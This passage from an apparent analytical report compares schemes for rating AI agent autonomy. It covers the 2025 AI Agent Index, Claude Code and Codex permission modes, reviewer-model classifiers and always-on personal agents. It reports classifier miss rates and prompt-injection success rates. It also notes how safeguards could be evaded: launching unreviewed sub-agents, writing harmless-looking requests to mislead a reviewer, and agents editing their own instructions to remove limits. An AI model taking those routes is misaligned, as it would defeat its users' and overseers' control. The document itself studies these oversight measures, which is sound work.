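Some sets of permissions also have no natural order. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) treats an agent's authority as a set of limits in several dimensions, such as resources, spending and required approvals. Authority A ranks no higher than authority B only if A is no more permissive in any dimension, so that B permits every action A permits. This produces a partial order, in which some pairs cannot be ranked.

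Suppose one trading agent may place orders of up to €10,000, but only for one company's shares, while another may buy any company's shares in orders of up to €1,000. Only the first can place a €5,000 order for that company's shares, and only the second can place a €500 order for any other company's. Neither has more authority than the other, but a ladder must either rank them or put them on the same rung. The owner could rank them by how much money each might lose, but that would rate risk, and it would depend on assumptions about the market that the permissions do not contain.

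### Schemes with several axes

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy alongside three other properties. Efficacy is the effect an agent can have, given its powers and how consequential its environment is. Goal complexity is how far it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They give AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools the same autonomy rating, A.3. But AlphaGo scores 1 on efficacy, because it can't affect anything outside the game, while Claude scores 3. Claude is also two levels higher on both goal complexity and generality. A regulator who looked only at autonomy would have no reason to treat the two differently.

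Safin and Balta use two axes, autonomy and agency, with five levels each. At the lowest level of agency, an agent can only work with the text it receives. The next three levels add safe local tools, read access to outside sources, and changes that are easy to reverse. At the top, an agent can make commitments that are hard to undo, such as payments or official filings. An agent that watches for new legislation and posts summaries to an internal page can be highly autonomous but has only read access to outside sources. They consider it workable even under strict regulation. An equally autonomous agent that files contracts in official records faces the highest barriers of any design they discuss.

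Software engineers have added an axis for the number of agents. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), Osmani argues that most debates about autonomy confuse how much one agent may do alone with how many agents run and who coordinates them. Li and colleagues compared eight agent platforms on six axes, including security and where the software runs. Each platform had a distinct profile, and none combined running mainly on the user's own machine with security fit for a large company, a gap that a ladder of autonomy could not have shown.

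These schemes use different axes. Beyond those above, *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) has seven dimensions about whether a system initiates anything itself, and the TrustX framework has twelve about risk. Users of these schemes also tend to combine the axes into one number again, and how they do so determines which information is lost. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) scores agents on four kinds of autonomy but bases much of its analysis on the product of two: how far an agent acts outside human approval, and how far it forms beliefs independently of its supervisors. An agent that scores 0.9 for acting outside approval and 0.2 for independent beliefs has a product of 0.18, as does one with the scores reversed. The two would need quite different supervision, because the first acts without approval but has beliefs its supervisors can largely predict, while the second mostly stays within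 what they approve but is hard for them to understand.

### The case for a shared label

People who have to act on ratings often can't use a profile with six or twelve entries. At ExxonMobil, lawyers and risk specialists assess agents alongside engineers, and Zheng and colleagues warn that such teams may apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. A company's rules also need thresholds, and a threshold based on a single level is easy to follow and check. Under the TrustX framework, for example, an L5 agent automatically falls into the high-risk tier, where the recommended controls include third-party validation.

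Supporters of levels usually point to J3016. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) credits the standard with giving users, manufacturers, engineers, regulators and insurers a common language, and proposes six similar levels for agents that work with data. Morris and colleagues cite the driving levels as a model for clear discussion of policy. Osmani argues for two axes but still arranges the practical advice as a single ladder from Level 0 to Level 5, with teams of agents only near the top.

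Driving automation is a precedent for a single scale, but driving was easier to classify. Cars all do much the same thing, and the person in the driver's seat has the familiar role of watching the road and taking the wheel if necessary. One AI agent might both edit code and answer customers, and its user might be able to stop it, approve its actions or only read a log. A J3016 level also describes only what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, and J3016 says that no set of tests can conclusively verify it. An equivalent label for an agent would describe the autonomy it was designed to have but would not show what a customer's settings permit.

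A single label is therefore easiest to defend when it has one purpose and a published rule for assigning it. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) rates research agents in several areas and reports the lowest result, so an agent that runs experiments at Level 3 but reasons and forms hypotheses at Level 2 is Level 2 overall. This rule sensibly avoids overstating competence, but it works badly as a warning, because an agent whose experiments are more advanced than its reasoning gets the same label as one at Level 2 throughout, even though it may be more dangerous.

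The TrustX framework instead sets an agent's risk tier by its worst score. An agent that scores 1, the lowest risk, on eleven dimensions and 3 on the twelfth goes into the high-risk tier, even though its average is only 1.17. This rule suits a warning, but a reviewer can't tell from the label alone whether the problem is access to medical records or the power to make payments.

### What a rating needs besides a number

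Anyone who publishes a rating should first specify the product and its version, the model, the tools and the permission settings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have a very different profile with another scaffold or in another environment. Settings also change quickly. A rating of Claude Code based on its default permissions in spring 2026 would have been out of date by September, because auto mode had become the default.

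An agent's independence varies from task to task. Shapira and colleagues' agents often needed people to install software for them, but one worked for hours to set up an email service, researching providers and correcting its own mistakes. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* accordingly reports autonomy separately for different fields of work and skills.

An agent's environment determines what its mistakes can affect. By default, OpenClaw can reach every file and password on a personal computer, but on Shapira and colleagues' virtual machines it could reach only the services they granted. The environment also affects whether a mistake can be undone. Zheng and colleagues point out that a company can undo an agent's changes to a code repository but not necessarily its commands to a chemical plant.

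Finally, the rating should specify what the user can still do, and until when. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of recorded failures, sorts agents into only two levels of autonomy. It counts an agent as highly autonomous whether the user approves a plan beforehand or sees only a summary afterwards. The study acknowledges that this hides what each user could have stopped. Osmani suggests asking how quickly someone would notice that an agent had gone wrong and how cleanly they could undo its work. The agent's own summary is weak evidence on either point, so Osmani also wants tests, logs or other records that people can check without relying on the agent.

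For the travel-booking agent, a rating with these details might read: "ChatGPT's cloud browser, December 2026, default website permissions, booking flights and hotels on public travel sites. It asks before opening a new site, signing in or paying, but chooses among offers without asking. The user can stop it or take over the browser until payment. After that, any refund depends on the airline and the hotel." A label such as "L4 with takeover" could precede this for quick sorting.

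## The 2025 AI Agent Index: thirty products rated from public documents

The 2025 AI Agent Index applies the five user roles of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* to products that people can buy or download. Staufer and eight colleagues, including Feng, released it in February 2026 and revised it in May. It describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It gives each one an autonomy rating, usually with a sentence or two of reasons, so readers can judge how much evidence supports the rating.

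### Choosing and grading the products

The researchers first asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each in a research mode, to name the most significant agents on the market. This produced 95 candidates, which the researchers compared with existing directories and discussed with two experts on the Chinese market. To qualify, an agent had to operate at L2 or above, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer and handle various loosely specified tasks. It also needed some public or commercial significance, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion or 10,000 Google searches. The product had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without programming.

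The Index excludes agents below L2, so its ratings can't show how common high autonomy is among AI agents in general. It also excludes specialist products, which is probably why two candidates, Devin and The AI Scientist, are not among the 30, although Feng and colleagues had placed them at L4 and L5. Claude Code qualified because people can use it for general tasks by having it write code.

The entry requirement is also less precise than it looks. Staufer and colleagues equate L2 with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3, at which a system needs input only on critical decisions, but that sounds more like L4.

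The 2025 AI Agent Index groups its 30 products by how people use them. Twelve are chat products, such as ChatGPT, Manus and Claude Code, which users direct by typing messages. Five are browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, though this group also includes agents that operate a phone or a desktop computer. The other 13 are enterprise products, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio and HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to automate office work.

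Seven of the nine researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 products, or 1,350 in total. Each researcher handled the same kinds of field for every product, which should make the autonomy ratings more consistent than if each had rated a few products. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the group resolved 37 discrepancies by discussion. This is less than 3% of the fields, but many fields, such as the developer's name, leave little room for dispute. The reviewers also checked existing entries instead of rating each product afresh, so the low rate isn't evidence that two people working separately would choose the same autonomy level.

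The raters used only public information, including documentation, demonstration videos and company policies. They opened accounts and explored the interfaces where they could, but they ran no experiments on how the agents behave. Even for open-source agents, they read the documentation and not the code. They sent each company its draft entries and gave it four weeks to reply. About a quarter responded, and the developers of only four products made substantive comments.

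Many enterprise products are platforms on which customers build their own agents. The raters graded the most capable agent that a user could readily configure on each platform, which also raises the ratings. A platform's rating may therefore reflect far more autonomy than a typical customer allows.

### The ratings by category

| Category | Range | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (12 products) | L1 to L3 | The agent carries out one set of actions, then waits for the next message |
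| Browser (5) | L4 to L5 | The agent works through the task with little opportunity for the user to steer it |
| Enterprise (13), during design | L1 to L2 | A person sets the triggers, actions and limits, sometimes with suggestions from an AI model |
| Enterprise (13), once deployed | L3 to L5 | An event starts the agent, which may finish without anyone's involvement |

An enterprise agent's level rises on deployment largely because events can then trigger it without a user's request. During design, an employee decides which events will trigger the agent and what it may do. Once the agent is deployed, a new email or a database change can start it, and there may be nobody at a screen to answer a question or notice a mistake. The employee gave instructions for such emails in general and has no say in how the agent handles a particular one.

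Suppose a manager sets up an agent in March to answer complaints, and it sends 400 replies in June. If the manager had requested each reply in a chat window, they would probably have read the first few and corrected the agent's tone. When each incoming complaint triggers a reply automatically, the agent can use the wrong tone in all 400 before anyone checks.

An agent that starts on a trigger reaches L5 only if it has no way to contact a person about obstacles or ambiguities. Zapier's agents start on triggers and run in the background, but the AI Agent Index's *Zapier Agents* entry rates them L3 to L4 in operation because they contact the user about such problems.

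Triggers also make it less clear who the user is. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. For a triggered agent, that could be the employee who configured it or the customer whose email started it. The ratings make sense only if the user is the employee, since the customer has no control over the agent and may not know it exists.

The category ranges have several exceptions. Staufer and colleagues base the range for chat products on three of the twelve: Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. In the same passage, they put "deep research", a chat feature for longer investigations, at L3 to L5, which is outside that range. Two other chat products, ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, reach L4 in their own entries.

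Browser agents also vary in autonomy. The AI Agent Index rates the Opera Neon browser only L3, because the user has to approve a plan before the agent starts and press a button at some later steps. Browser Use is rated L5, but while the paper gives it as an example of a browser agent, the AI Agent Index website lists it as an enterprise product. Claude Code, a chat product, is more autonomous than Opera Neon, at least when Claude Code's user has turned on auto-approve.

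### What the individual ratings mean

The raters gave many products a range instead of a single level. The table shows eight ratings as of the end of 2025, with each product's category from the website.

| Product | Category | Rating | Raters' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | Enterprise | L5 | They saw no way to interact beyond assigning the task |
| Comet | Browser | L4 to L5 | The user has no real chance to take over or give feedback |
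| Breeze | Enterprise | L1 to L3 in design, L5 when triggered | It can run in the background without approval |
| ChatGPT Agent | Chat | L2 to L4 | The user can take over, but the agent sometimes continues without an answer |
| Claude Code | Chat | L1 to L4 | Its autonomy depends on the mode the user selects |
| Zapier Agents | Enterprise | L1 to L3 in design, L3 to L4 in operation | It contacts the user about obstacles and ambiguities |
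| Opera Neon | Browser | L3 | It asks for feedback and for approval of its plan |
| Codex | Chat | L1 to L3 | Its tasks are often narrow, and it returns to the user for instructions |

The raters gave Comet a range of L4 to L5 in its AI Agent Index entry because they had not encountered a situation in which it asked for approval, so they couldn't choose between the two levels. Even an L4 agent might complete a few ordinary errands without asking. Asking Comet to buy something would have been a better test. The paper nevertheless describes Comet's autonomy as the highest in the Index, even though Browser Use is rated L5 without a range and Breeze reaches L5 when triggered.

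Comet may also have changed before the Index's cutoff. *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, which the Indian accountants' institute (ICAI) had published by 20 November 2025, describes a new choice for users, who could browse manually, let the assistant browse once, or let it act automatically whenever it saw an opportunity. An L4 rating could still be right, because someone who makes this choice at the start may still have little influence afterwards. But "browse once" is a form of approval, and the Index lists Comet's approval requirements as "Not applicable".

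OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is rated as a range because it combines features of several levels. According to its Index entry, the user can take control of the browser and hand it back, which is typical of L2. The agent can ask for feedback, as at L3, but sometimes continues if the user doesn't reply, as at L4. All of this can happen in one session, so the range doesn't mean that a user could set the agent to L2. Staufer and colleagues add that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences, because the same chat window is used for ordinary questions and for actions on websites.

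Claude Code users can choose its level of autonomy. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry compares plan mode to a simple chatbot, at the bottom of the range, and rates Claude Code at L4 when auto-approve is on. Anthropic changed the default in August 2026. The range is still informative, but it never showed where most users were within it.

Breeze is rated L1 to L3 while an employee builds an agent by filling in a template, and L5 when the finished agent is triggered by changes in the company's data. By default, Breeze requires approval for actions when someone creates an agent, but triggered agents can work in the background without it. The L5 rating therefore describes what the platform permits, and an agent will be less autonomous if the company keeps the approvals. Breeze's tools mainly affect the company's own databases and software, which limits the damage outside the company, whereas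 Comet has a similar rating but can act on any website its user can reach.

For ChatGPT Agent, "up to L4" means that the agent may continue without an answer from the user, while for Claude Code it means that the user can turn off most approvals. A company can lock the approval setting in Claude Code, but it would need OpenAI to change ChatGPT Agent to make it wait for an answer.

### Stop controls and the definition of Level 5

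Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. They name four that run autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx Orchestrate and the automation platform n8n. The other six are in neither group. Products without a documented stop control may well have one, but an employee trying to halt a faulty agent needs to know where it is.

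On some enterprise platforms, the only way to stop an agent is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. If one agent began sending customers incorrect invoices, the company might also have to shut down the agents that were answering support requests correctly. This gives staff a reason to hesitate when they should act quickly.

The raters' guide defines L5, the top rating, as leaving the user "no means for user involvement", which seems to exclude any product with a stop button. Yet the Index's entries for Comet and Browser Use both record that the user can pause or stop the agent at any time. Feng and colleagues' original definition partly resolves this conflict, because it allows an off-switch as long as the user cannot steer the agent.

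Pausing is harder to reconcile with L5, since Feng and colleagues list it among the controls a user has as a consultant at L3. L5 is too high if a user can pause Browser Use, type a correction and let it resume, but it may be right if pausing only freezes the agent. The Index doesn't distinguish these cases, and it uses the same sentence about pausing or stopping for Opera Neon, rated L3, and Browser Use, rated L5.

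The highest autonomy ratings are the least certain because they depend on a product lacking controls, and a rater who doesn't find a control can't be sure that none exists. For Browser Use, a rater could have searched the framework's published code for a way to send corrections, or tried to interrupt the agent, but the Index's method excluded both. The Index's wording also varies, from "no means" of involvement during a task to users who "cannot easily" intervene.

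The 2025 AI Agent Index reports that four of the five browser agents it covers ask the user before high-risk steps such as signing in or paying. Such stops are typical of L4, which suggests that very few browser agents reach the upper end of the category's L4 to L5 range.

Observers also need to see what the agent does. Ten of the 30 products show detailed records of their actions along with the model's reasoning, and six show only summarised reasoning. For many enterprise platforms, the public documents don't make clear whether customers can monitor individual runs. A triggered agent without activity logs or an off-switch would give its user less control than L5 describes, but the Index could not rate it higher because L5 is its top level.

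### Which 13 products?

The figure of 13 agents at "frontier levels of autonomy" appears on the AI Agent Index website, including its *Further Details* page, and in the University of Cambridge press release *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Neither source lists the 13 agents or gives the rule for counting them. A note in the press release places many browser agents at Levels 4 and 5, so "frontier" probably refers to those two levels.

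On that reading, the ratings in the paper and in the product entries come close to 13 without identifying the list:

| Evidence of L4 or L5 | Products | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The product's own rating reaches L4 or L5 | Browser Use, Comet, Breeze, ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Zapier Agents | 6 |
| The paper names it among platforms whose deployed agents often run at L3 to L5 | Glean, Gemini Enterprise, watsonx Orchestrate, Copilot Studio, n8n, OpenAI's AgentKit | 12 |
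| It is one of the other browser agents, a category the paper puts at L4 to L5 | ChatGPT Atlas, Mobile-Agent, ByteDance's UI-TARS-desktop | 15 |

The products in the first two rows add up to one too few, and including the third row makes the total two too many. The second row is also weak evidence about any single platform, because the group's range starts at L3. The third row is no stronger, because Opera Neon is in the same category and is rated only L3.

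The website lists ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as the four of the 13 with agent-specific safety evaluations. But the AI Agent Index rates Codex at L1 to L3, and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a Google model, is not one of the 30 products. "Frontier" may depend on something besides an L4 or L5 rating, or the website may combine the count of autonomous products with a separate list of evaluated systems. In the second case, only ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code clearly belong among the 13, and the ratio of four in 13 is too favourable to developers.

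These statements are not enough to reproduce the list of 13 with confidence. Staufer and colleagues have deposited their annotations on Zenodo, a public archive for research data, but a recount would still need a rule for products rated across a range of levels. Claude Code counts if one L4 setting is enough, but both it and ChatGPT Agent drop out if a product must stay at L4 or above whenever it runs. Staufer and colleagues also report that users cannot easily steer five of the 30 products once a task has started. Five may be a better estimate of how many came close to L5 in practice, though this figure is also based on documents and demonstrations.

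By this count, high autonomy was a common option among prominent agents at the end of 2025, but the count does not measure how often people used it. The products have also changed since then. For example, OpenAI discontinued the Atlas browser on 9 August 2026, according to an updated version of IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

### Dependence on three model families

Most of the highly autonomous products are browser agents or deployed enterprise agents. Staufer and colleagues also found that almost all the products in the index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Only those three companies and Chinese developers run their own models, and most other developers build a scaffold around a model they do not control. Opera, for example, tells customers that Neon mainly uses models from OpenAI and Google and selects one to suit the task. Breeze supports only OpenAI's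 models.

The division between Chinese and other products is not clear-cut. Manus, whose developer has Chinese origins, was built partly on an American model. Its co-founder Ji Yichao said that it used Claude and modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen, according to a March report in Fortune (2025). The raters could not determine Comet's underlying model. The Index counts products, so it doesn't show how much each model family is used.

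If GPT became more expensive, went offline or became less safe after an update, many products that rely on it could be affected at once, including ones whose customers don't know which model they use. Staufer told the University of Cambridge that such a problem could "cascade across hundreds of AI agents". The effect would be worse for agents that run unattended, because fewer people would be watching when their behaviour changed.

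Nine of the 13 enterprise products let customers choose among models from different companies. This helps if one supplier raises its prices or goes offline. It helps less with a weakness that all three model families share, and during a large outage many customers would switch to the same two alternatives.

Concentration also helps safety testing, since evaluators can learn about many products by studying a few models. However, Breeze, ChatGPT Agent and Codex all run on OpenAI models, and their highest ratings are L5, L4 and L3 respectively. The differences come mainly from the triggers, approvals and controls around the model. Testing the model alone might show how often it misreads an instruction, but not whether a person will have a chance to correct the mistake before the agent acts on it.

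## Coding agents, personal agents and agent teams: what their settings permit

Since the cutoff of the 2025 AI Agent Index, developers have changed the settings of several products it covers and released agents that run around the clock. The Index also left out specialist products such as Devin. The ratings below therefore apply Feng and colleagues' definitions to what developers have published about these products. They describe the autonomy each product is designed and permitted to have, and testing the products might give different results.

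Each rating depends on what makes the agent stop for its user. As in the original definition, L5 also requires that the user cannot steer the agent while it works, so an agent that never asks anything but accepts corrections is rated L4.

### Claude Code's permission modes

Anthropic gives Claude Code six permission modes, which determine what the agent may do without asking.

| Mode | What runs without the user's consent | What still reaches the user | Level |
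|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and other read-only actions | Most edits, commands and network requests | L3 |
| Accept edits | Also edits and simple file commands in the working folder | Other commands and network requests | L3 |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | The finished plan | L2 |
| Auto | Whatever a second model lets through | Actions the user has marked "ask", and repeated blocks | L4 |
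| Don't ask | Read-only actions and a list approved in advance | Nothing, because the software refuses everything else | L4, or L5 if unattended |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Actions marked "ask", and deletion of critical folders | L4, or L5 if unattended |

Manual mode is the hardest to place because its prompts request approval, like those of an L4 agent, but appear before nearly every edit or command. A user who reads them can redirect the work at each step, which is closer to the consultant's role at L3. Plan mode is L2 because the user can open the draft plan in a text editor and rewrite it before the agent changes any code, much as the L2 user does in Feng and colleagues' example. One option on the plan approval screen accepts the plan and switches to auto mode, so a single keypress takes the session from L2 to L4.

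"Don't ask" mode is one of the strictest, despite its name. The software denies every action that would otherwise need consent and blocks the tool the agent uses to ask the user questions. A company might use this mode to run a fixed set of tests overnight. If a script starts that job and nobody can answer or correct the agent, the job is L5, although the agent can do far less damage than an L4 agent in auto mode.

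Bypass mode is the most permissive. Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments and warns that it offers no protection against prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction. The user's "deny" rules still apply. Claude Code also prompts the user before it runs a command that it recognises as deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. In a terminal, if the user doesn't answer within two minutes, the software refuses the command and the agent carries on. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, by contrast, the action goes ahead unless the user vetoes it in time. Users can switch off even this prompt with a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

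Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default, at the top of the autonomy range the Index gave it in 2025. However, sessions still start in manual mode at organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law.

### How auto mode decides

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company describes two older ways to escape constant prompts. Users could confine the agent to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer that takes effort to configure, or they could turn the prompts off altogether. Auto mode is a compromise between the two, and Anthropic calls its reviewing model the classifier. Anthropic describes the order of decisions, which in simplified form is:

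1. If the action matches one of the user's rules, the software allows it, refuses it or asks the user, as the rule requires.
2. If the action only reads something, or edits a file in the working folder, it usually goes ahead without review.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try another route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

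The fourth step works only if a user is present. In an unattended run without a separate channel for approvals, the software blocks the action and the agent continues.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as deploying software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk and merging code that no human has approved. It also blocks the agent from launching another agent that runs without approvals or a sandbox, which would let it easily bypass the review.

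When Claude Code itself sends the request to the classifier, it includes the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls but leaves out the results of those calls, so text from a hostile web page cannot reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also has to assess actions such as deletions without the file contents that led the agent to propose them.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the classifier blocks the agent from uploading code until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the reason for it no longer applies. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the transcript, so it can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a "deny" rule.

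Anthropic says that auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. The new default therefore reduces consultation as well as approval, and consultation is what distinguishes L3 from L4.

### The published error rates

Anthropic's first figures date from March 2026. According to a summary by the technology blog gu-log (2026), the classifier works in two stages. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while the full system wrongly blocked only 0.4%. But the full system also missed more of the actions it should have blocked. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% for the first stage alone to 17% for the full system. The 17% is about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial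 attempts to leak data, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

In August, Anthropic compared auto mode's classifier with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of the time.

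Testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943. The other 110 got past both. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful in real projects. The study does show that a permission prompt is a poor safeguard when the person answering it has little reason to read it.

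Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap. Anthropic then worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the classifier against deliberately malicious actions and strengthen it. This cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

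An outside test produced a much worse result. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers ran Claude Code on 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, in how many objects a request might cover and how risky the environment was. Of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, auto mode stopped 27 and missed 115, or 81%. Some of the misses result from the design, because edits in the working folder skip the classifier. Among the "Tier 3" actions, which the classifier does review, auto mode still missed 70.3%. The test used Sonnet 4.6, an older model, and besthub.dev's account is second-hand.

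The 11% and 81% miss rates can both be right because the tests measured different things. Anthropic's test involved commands that were dangerous in almost any context. In the outside test, the classifier had to detect when an ordinary-looking action went beyond what a particular user wanted. For example, if a user says "clean up the old jobs" and the agent cancels every job on a ticket, the command may look harmless. The classifier seems much better at recognising dangerous commands than misunderstandings, although users probably encounter misunderstandings far more often.

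### Codex and Devin

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on its coding agent, Codex. The sandbox determines what the agent can technically reach, and the approval policy determines when it must ask. By default, in a folder under version control, Codex can edit files and run commands inside its workspace without asking. It needs approval to use the network or change anything outside that workspace. An L4 agent stops for consequential actions like these, so the default is L4.

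This is higher than the L1 to L3 that the Index gave Codex at the end of 2025. The Index's raters emphasised how often Codex returned to the user for new instructions, whereas the approval settings govern what happens within a task. A user who gives Codex many small tasks in a row could reasonably prefer the Index's rating.

The most permissive setting, full access, removes both the sandbox and the approvals. According to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), users of the desktop app have to enable this mode in the settings before it appears in the menu. The main restraint on the agent is then the model's training to follow policy, which the user's computer does not enforce. OpenAI also says that a call to a connected app always needs approval if the tool is labeled "destructive", but this safeguard depends on the tool's developer applying the label.

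Developers can instead turn off approvals and keep the sandbox. For automated code checks, OpenAI suggests combining "never ask" with read-only access. Like "don't ask" in Claude Code, this combination is L5 when a script runs it unattended, even though the agent cannot change any files. The settings also change often. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) records that OpenAI had retired a stricter approval policy, "untrusted", by the end of August.

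Codex has its own version of auto mode, Auto-review, in which a second agent approves or refuses requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted a person before Auto-review, but the second agent approved 713 and refused seven. After four refusals the first agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

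On artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of the agent's overeager actions and 99.3% of three kinds of prompt injection. In a less favourable comparison commissioned by Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection attacks ten times each against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time under full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two thirds. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on Claude models without it succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode explains little of that result. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

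The only rating for Devin, Cognition's coding agent, dates from June 2025, when Feng and colleagues put it at L4. It does not establish Devin's default or most permissive setting in December 2026. Claude Code and Codex have changed since that rating, which is a good reason not to assume it still applies to Devin.

### When the approver is a model

The reviewing model's approvals do not count as user involvement, because it did not make the initial request and so is not the user in Feng and colleagues' sense. If they did count, a developer could keep any agent at L4 by having one model approve another's actions with no person present. Claude Code and Codex remain L4 in their reviewed modes because some decisions still reach a person, who can also interrupt the work. At OpenAI's illustrative rate of three questions in 10,000 actions, that person would be an observer for most of the session.

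A reviewing model also can't do everything a human approver can. It can block an action, but it can't supply a password or decide that the user would now prefer a cheaper solution. It has to infer consent from what the user has already said or written. If a developer asks an agent to shrink a database and the agent proposes deleting customer records from 2019, a person might remember that the tax office still needs them. A reviewing model would have that information only if someone had put it in the instructions.

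Unlike people, the model does not tire. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as at the start, while the testers got steadily worse. Trębacz and colleagues emphasise another advantage of separating the roles. The main agent is trained to finish the task, which pushes it to treat an approval as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer's only task is to judge the request.

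The reviewer and the agent may still share weaknesses, particularly when they come from the same model family. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not defend against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. Such an agent could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. They also found that testers could sometimes mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

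The label "L4" now covers both a product whose user approves each consequential action and one whose user is told about three in 10,000. A more specific label, such as "L4, a model approves, exceptions go to the user", would show the difference.

### Personal agents that stay on

A coding agent normally starts when somebody gives it a task, but dots, the ChatGPT assistants OpenAI launched in September 2026, keep working between conversations, each on its own cloud computer. OpenAI extended them to its $20-a-month plan on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television its user bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

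Nobody asked for that particular refund, and the closest thing to a request was the standing assignment to look for savings, which the user may have given months ago. The five-level scale starts from a user's request, so it grades how an agent carries out a task and doesn't account for agents that find tasks themselves. A dot and a coding agent can therefore both be L4, even though only the dot decides when there is something to do.

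What a dot may do without asking depends on the action:

- **Purchases.** The user approves every one, as Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports. With ChatGPT Wallet, which is available only in the United States, the user reviews the items and the total and confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this over time.
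- **Signing in.** The user approves the use of a saved password, but only once per session. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) points out that the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies.
- **Email and other actions.** Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that dots can send email through accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* leaves it to the user to choose what the dot does on its own, which presumably includes email.

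A user who approves a dot's sign-in to an electricity supplier's website so that it can read a bill also gives it access to a site where customers can change their tariff. Whether the dot asks again before changing the tariff depends on its other controls. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules and a separate check before dots act.

Dots are L4 by default because they plan and work alone but stop for credentials and payments. L4 also appears to be their maximum, because the user can redirect or pause a dot at any time and OpenAI does not yet let anyone waive approval for purchases.

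Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free where it is available. Keverenge mentions two of its uses, watching eBay listings and flagging emails the user might have missed. Neither requires permission to buy or send anything, so these examples cannot support a rating. They show little about what Muse may do when a user grants it more permissions.

OpenClaw, the open-source program that Shapira and colleagues studied, has the fewest fixed limits of the three. In that study, its agents answered routine email without asking. On a personal computer, OpenClaw's default access would also let it spend money through a shop account whose password is stored there. The agents in the study could edit their own instructions, so they could remove a restriction such as "ask before sending email".

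This configuration is L4 because the owner can send a correction at any time, but the owner may be asleep when one is needed, and nothing makes the agent wait. The level also depends heavily on the surrounding software. OpenAI runs persistent agents like OpenClaw internally, but combines them with the Codex sandbox, Auto-review and monitoring.

### Teams of agents

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

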